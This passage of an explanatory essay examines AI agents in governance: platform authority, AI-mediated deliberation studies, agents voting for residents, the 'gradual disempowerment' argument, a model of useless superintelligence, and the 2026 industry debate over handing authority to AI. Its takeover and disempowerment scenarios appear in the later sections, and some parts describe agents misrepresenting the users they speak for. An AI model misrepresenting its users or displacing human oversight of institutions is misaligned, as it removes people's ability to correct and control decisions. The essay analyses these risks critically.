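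Baronchelli, who worked on the naming-game experiments, expects a few large platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli would prefer to divide authority among institutions with different powers, as existing markets do. A stock exchange, for example, can halt trading but doesn't write securities law or decide lawsuits.

Tight control by a platform has advantages, because the platform can see what is happening and act immediately. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93. Amazon could have prevented this with a simple price limit, without involving any other authority. In the simulated town, the honest platform also prevented crime as well as the decentralised system did.

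Platforms are less suited to problems that extend beyond them. Baronchelli describes research by Laurito and colleagues in which AI models choosing between comparable products favoured those with AI-written descriptions more than human evaluators did. A potter who writes her own descriptions might therefore lose sales on every site where customers use agents. No single platform would have caused this or could fix it. She would need an authority that could test several companies' agents and order changes.

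A platform may also have a financial interest in a dispute, for instance if it earns a commission from the seller a customer is complaining about. Competition between platforms limits the influence of that interest only if people can leave without losing too much. A seller whose record of 500 good sales exists on just one platform can't easily go elsewhere, even if the platform treats it badly. Credentials that work across platforms would make a seller's threat to leave more credible, so they would be useful even where platforms keep most of the power.

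When authority is divided, each body can tell the potter that her complaint belongs to another, and several institutions may take weeks to agree on something a platform could do in a second. A sensible division would let platforms block transactions and suspend agents immediately, and give appeals to a body that earns nothing from the trades. The cheating platform in the simulated town is some evidence for separating the operator from the judge, but the researchers wrote the cheating into the test, so it doesn't show how often real platforms would abuse both roles.

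## Public decisions and human influence over institutions

A town's budget binds everyone who lives there, whereas a seller who dislikes one marketplace's rules can try another. Suppose a town has $1 million to spend on road repairs, a swimming pool and a night bus, and can't afford all three. AI agents could help residents discuss the options, speak for residents who stay at home, or decide how to spend the money. As agents do more of this work, the town needs less from its residents. Some researchers fear that institutions will gradually stop serving people they don't need.

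### Helping residents deliberate

In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published a large test of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
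2. A language model drafts many statements, for example 32, that might express common ground.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winner or the top few.
5. Members criticise the statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts.

The fourth step uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the draft that beats every other in head-to-head comparisons, if there is one. Suppose 40 of 100 residents most want to spend the money on roads, with a split between roads and the pool as their second choice, 35 prefer the pool, then the split, and 25 prefer the split, then the pool. Roads have the most first choices, but the split wins because it beats roads by 60 to 40 and the pool by 65 to 35. According to Tessler and colleagues,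 this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people liked.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators. That is a small majority, but the AI took seconds and the mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterward, and the findings held in a demographically representative British sample. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views more than their share.

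An AI can also prepare people for a discussion without writing anything for them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three, and each group discussed one of three disputed policies. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

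Discussions in groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those in the video groups and 0.27 higher than those in the writing groups. A gain of 0.31 would put the average chatbot group ahead of about 62% of the video groups. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed, which is where a town would most want it. However, the same AI model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may be biased towards the kinds of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of a second model and had people check a sample of 108 messages.

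In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), the experiment closest to the town's case, groups of three divided money among charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both with and without an AI facilitator, and people felt about equally heard. So AI mediation doesn't improve every discussion, and it may help less when people don't strongly disagree to begin with.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes an objection by the scholar Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. If the pool's supporters have a good case that most residents haven't understood, a statement that everyone can accept may leave it out. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A town that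 used an AI mediator could therefore get a smoother meeting but a less representative group of residents.

### Speaking for residents who stay at home

Even with a good mediator, most residents won't write an opinion on every line of a budget. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested a public website where agents do this for their users. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and can then join discussions on its own. It writes an opinion, sometimes proposes a joint statement, and ranks all the proposals. The site uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings. By the time of the study, it had hosted 159 agents and 140 discussions.

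Within a discussion, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after an interview, where 1 is the maximum. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The exact gap is uncertain because Low and colleagues had only 33 opinions based on interviews, and people who sit through an interview may hold more unusual views. But if 1,000 residents have never told their agents anything about night buses, the town may count the underlying model's default answer 1,000 times.

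Users could correct their agents at any time. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 revised one. Some of the others were presumably satisfied, but many may never have checked what their agents had submitted. A correction didn't change what the agent had already submitted to other discussions.

A budget raises a further difficulty because it must specify an amount for the pool. Low and colleagues had two AI judges compare ten ways of producing a final statement. The site's own method matched the agents' views best, but its statements scored only 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how ready they were to put into practice. A single model told simply to be specific produced statements that scored 2.9 and 3.9 but matched the agents' views less well. People can easily agree that the town should have good facilities if contentious measures, such as closing a road, are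 left out.

### Whether predicting a vote represents the voter

Low and colleagues cite a definition by Jarrett and others, under which an agent represents you if the group reaches the same outcome with your agent as it would have with you. Representation in this sense depends on accuracy, which is still poor. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested AI models set up to answer questions as particular people would. These models captured individuals' thinking only slightly better than models with an empty profile did, and they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

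When agents vote on residents' behalf, predicting one group's preferences less accurately than another's can change the result. Suppose 520 renters want the night bus and 480 homeowners want road repairs. If the agents predict 80% of each group correctly, the bus wins by 512 votes to 488. If they predict 90% of homeowners and 70% of renters correctly, their overall accuracy is still about 80%, but road repairs win by 588 to 412.

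To represent someone, an agent needs that person's permission as well as accurate predictions, and the person needs to be able to correct or dismiss it. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) describes models that predict legislators' votes from their tweets and speeches, so that outside groups can decide where to direct their resources. Even if a lobbyist used such a model to predict every vote correctly, it would still serve the lobbyist's interests.

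*One Person, One Bot* (2025) favours agents that represent people as a lawyer does over agents that copy them. The two can vote differently. If a resident's agent learns during a debate that the public pool's roof is unsafe, a copy should still vote as the uninformed resident would have, but a lawyer-like agent should use the new information. Elected politicians face the same choice between following their voters' wishes and using their own judgement, but voters can watch politicians and vote them out, whereas few people could supervise an agent that votes on 300 budget items a year.

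The town would probably be safest if agents read the documents, warned residents about items that affect them and recommended a vote, while residents cast the votes themselves. This would give up some of the extra participation that letting agents vote for residents might bring. Low and colleagues warn that agents that misrepresent their users could distort decisions while making participation look broad, which would be worse than visibly low turnout.

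### Letting agents decide

Many cities let residents vote on which local projects to fund, a practice called participatory budgeting. The city then needs a rule that turns the votes into a list of projects it can afford. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) use language models to search for better rules. They note a proven trade-off between total benefit and fairness.

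Suppose the town can fund five small projects. All 60 northern residents support the same five projects in the north, and all 40 southern residents support the same five in the south. If the town funds the most popular projects, all five go to the north. Each northerner gets five projects they wanted, for a total of 300, and southerners get none. If the town funds three in the north and two in the south, the total falls to 180 + 80 = 260, but every resident gets at least two projects they wanted.

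An agent can calculate both totals, but it can't show that 300 is better than 260 without taking a position on what the south deserves. When agents help to design a rule, the council can still take that position in public, and residents can check whether the town followed the rule. If an agent picks the projects directly, the position may be hidden in its instructions or training. A council could keep the power to reject the agent's budget, but that power would be of little use once nobody at the town hall knew how to write another budget.

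### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over whole economies and governments in much the same way, without any agent trying to take power. They start from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them, which gives people influence beyond visible means such as voting and boycotts. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army and police, and soldiers can refuse orders. States expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have often been less responsive to them.

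The next premise is that AI reduces this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others, but AI may eventually do almost any mental work. Suppose 5,000 households each pay the town $2,000 a year, or $10 million in total. If a tenth of them leave in protest, the town loses $1 million. Now suppose an automated data centre pays $9 million and the households pay $200 each. The same protest would cost the town $100,000, while losing the data centre would cost it $9 million. The council would then have a strong reason to put the data centre owner's concerns ahead of the households'.

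Competition pushes institutions to rely on AI even if their leaders don't want to. A company that has people review every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Critch and Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because those deals close faster. The companies' agents cooperate very well, but people are no longer parties to the deals. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, especially over defence.

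Kulveit and colleagues conclude from these premises that human influence may fade even if every agent does exactly what its principal asks. They don't expect the economy, the state and culture to keep one another in check, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby governments and shape public opinion. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but have little influence. In the worst, they can no longer afford land and energy that AI systems use more profitably.

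The evidence is strongest for the first premise, though even that is mixed. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and it still taxes its citizens. The second premise is mostly a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' share of American income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If that share fell sharply while the economy grew, it would be an early sign that they are right.

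### Ownership, votes, law and loyal agents

People who lose their wages could live on profits if they own enough shares in the companies that own the AI, but many people have almost none. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument by Millidge that ownership doesn't preserve power when an economy changes fast. English landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost influence to entrepreneurs. They didn't generally become destitute, however, so the example supports the milder outcome better than the worst one.

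Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. How dangerous that is depends largely on whether votes would still protect people. Politicians court retired people, who do little paid work, because they turn out at elections. But retired people live in countries that still need their children to work and serve, so their influence may not rest on votes alone. Elections also protect people only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers refuse to help a losing government stay in power, so on this view replacing soldiers and police with AI is much more dangerous than replacing tax clerks.

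Laws could require human approval for important decisions or limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect them to be stopgaps, because companies will try to evade costly rules and countries that adopt them may fall behind. Rich countries do keep some costly rules, such as bans on child labour, despite foreign competition. But those bans also gave them better-educated workers, so the example partly supports the claim that a state treats people well when it needs them.

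The reply that relies most on AI is to give everyone a loyal agent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest agents that could defend people's interests and keep up with automated institutions. A resident's agent might find a clause on page 350 of the budget that closes the local clinic, and alert the clinic's patients before the council votes. But the agents on Habermolt tended to write similar opinions even when they had long notes about their users, and richer residents might have better agents, as in private deals. If the town no longer needs a resident's taxes, a loyal agent can't change that either. It helps people use the influence they have, so it is most valuable while votes and laws still work.

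*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes a different assumption in scenarios of this kind, that technology advances without interruption while people lose their influence. If millions of people lost their incomes, demand might collapse or governments might fall, and either could halt investment in AI. That would interrupt the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though the interruption might also be bad for people.

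None of these replies refutes the argument, but together they make the worst outcome seem far from inevitable, because several protections would have to fail and people could notice some of that failure as it happened.

### A model in which superintelligence is useless

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an equilibrium model in which far more capable agents bring no economic benefit to people or weaker agents, because the two groups never trade.

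The simplest version has two parties, A and B, and a fixed amount of money. In each round, A spends a fraction p of its money on B's products and the rest on its own. B spends a fraction q of its money on A's products. Money that a party spends on its own products stays with it. Over time, A ends up with a share q/(p + q) of all the money. If A gets a benefit of a per dollar from its own products and b per dollar from B's, its long-run benefit per round is

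q[pb + (1 − p)a]/(p + q).

Suppose B spends all its money on A's products (q = 1). If A buys only from itself, it ends up holding all the money and gets a. If A buys only from B, each holds half the money and A gets b/2. Buying from B is worthwhile only if B's products are at least twice as good per dollar. If B spends only a fraction q of its money on A's products, less money returns to A, and b has to be at least a(1 + 1/q). When q is a quarter, B's products have to be at least five times as good.

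Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two people. They assume that a dollar spent on either powerful agent's products benefits any buyer more than a dollar spent on either person's. A powerful agent therefore never buys from people, because it gets more by buying from itself and keeps the money. People who bought from the powerful agents would never get that money back. If they spent 10% of their remaining money on those agents each round, they would have about 35% left after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. In equilibrium, people trade only with one another and are as well off as they would be if the powerful agents didn't exist.

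This result depends on several assumptions. Cai and colleagues count only long-run benefits, so anything people gain before their money runs out has no value. Suppose a dollar buys a benefit of 1 per round from other people, or 100 once from a powerful agent. If people discount future benefits by a factor of 0.95 per round, the steady benefit is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 today, so buying from the powerful agent is much better. Cai and colleagues also assume that the amount of money is fixed and that each party always spends the same fractions of its money.

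In the model, the powerful agents also keep everything they earn. If people owned them or could tax them, money would flow back to people. Suppose a tax returned 10% of the agents' money to people every round. By the formula above, people would gain from spending everything on the agents' products if those were at least 11 times as good per dollar, which is plausible for a superintelligence. So the model is a good argument for ownership and taxation, although it wasn't intended as one.

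#### Comparative advantage

The assumption about benefits per dollar rules out the usual reason for trade. Economists have argued since David Ricardo in 1817 that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI agent can design 100 websites or plan 20 gardens in an hour, while a person can design one website or plan two gardens. The agent gives up five websites for each garden it plans, while the person gives up only half a website.

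If a person and an AI agent trade one garden plan for two websites, both gain. The person can spend an hour planning two gardens and receive four websites, instead of using that hour to make one. The agent gets each garden plan for two websites instead of five. The person is worse at both jobs but gives up only half a website to plan a garden, while the agent gives up five. Cai and colleagues don't distinguish between different products, though they plan to in future work, and they don't let people cut their prices until a powerful agent wants to buy. Their theorem follows from its assumptions, but comparative advantage makes it a poor forecast of real trade.

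Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a decent income, however. Suppose a company can run another copy of the agent for $1 an hour, and that copy plans 20 gardens an hour. Nobody will then pay a person more than 5 cents a plan, so a person who plans two gardens an hour earns at most 10 cents. The agent might not trade at all if explaining the garden to a person costs more than it saves. People would also have to buy food grown on land that AI companies might want for data centres. Comparative advantage is therefore a good answer to Cai and colleagues, but not to Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about people's income and influence rather than whether any trade happens.

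### The dispute among AI company leaders

In November 2026, the heads of leading AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the industry had largely accepted that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. Ball argued that people in the industry agree on this because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good, and urged the audience to reject the idea. Ball published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that gives only Ball's own views.

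A week later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

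Executives at rival companies took the other side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, went further by supporting limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

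Anthropic CEO Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he opposes letting AI govern society but thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would still slow or stop some uses, for example to limit job losses. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier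 remarks.

The stated positions of Altman, Wang and Amodei are closer than the debate makes them seem. All three reject government by AI, their companies all sell systems that do more and more work without human help, and they all have a commercial interest in sounding responsible. The more important disagreement is over Amodei's distinction, because Kulveit and colleagues think that control can pass to AI one completed task at a time.

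In the town, the agent that drafts the budget is completing a task, and the councillors who vote on it are governing. But if the draft is 400 pages long and the councillors get it the evening before the vote, they will probably approve whatever the agent wrote. OpenAI's proposed limits wouldn't prevent this, since an agent doesn't need to be superintelligent to write a budget too long to read in time. The town could test whether the councillors control the budget by having them reject a draft one year and seeing if they could produce another before the deadline.
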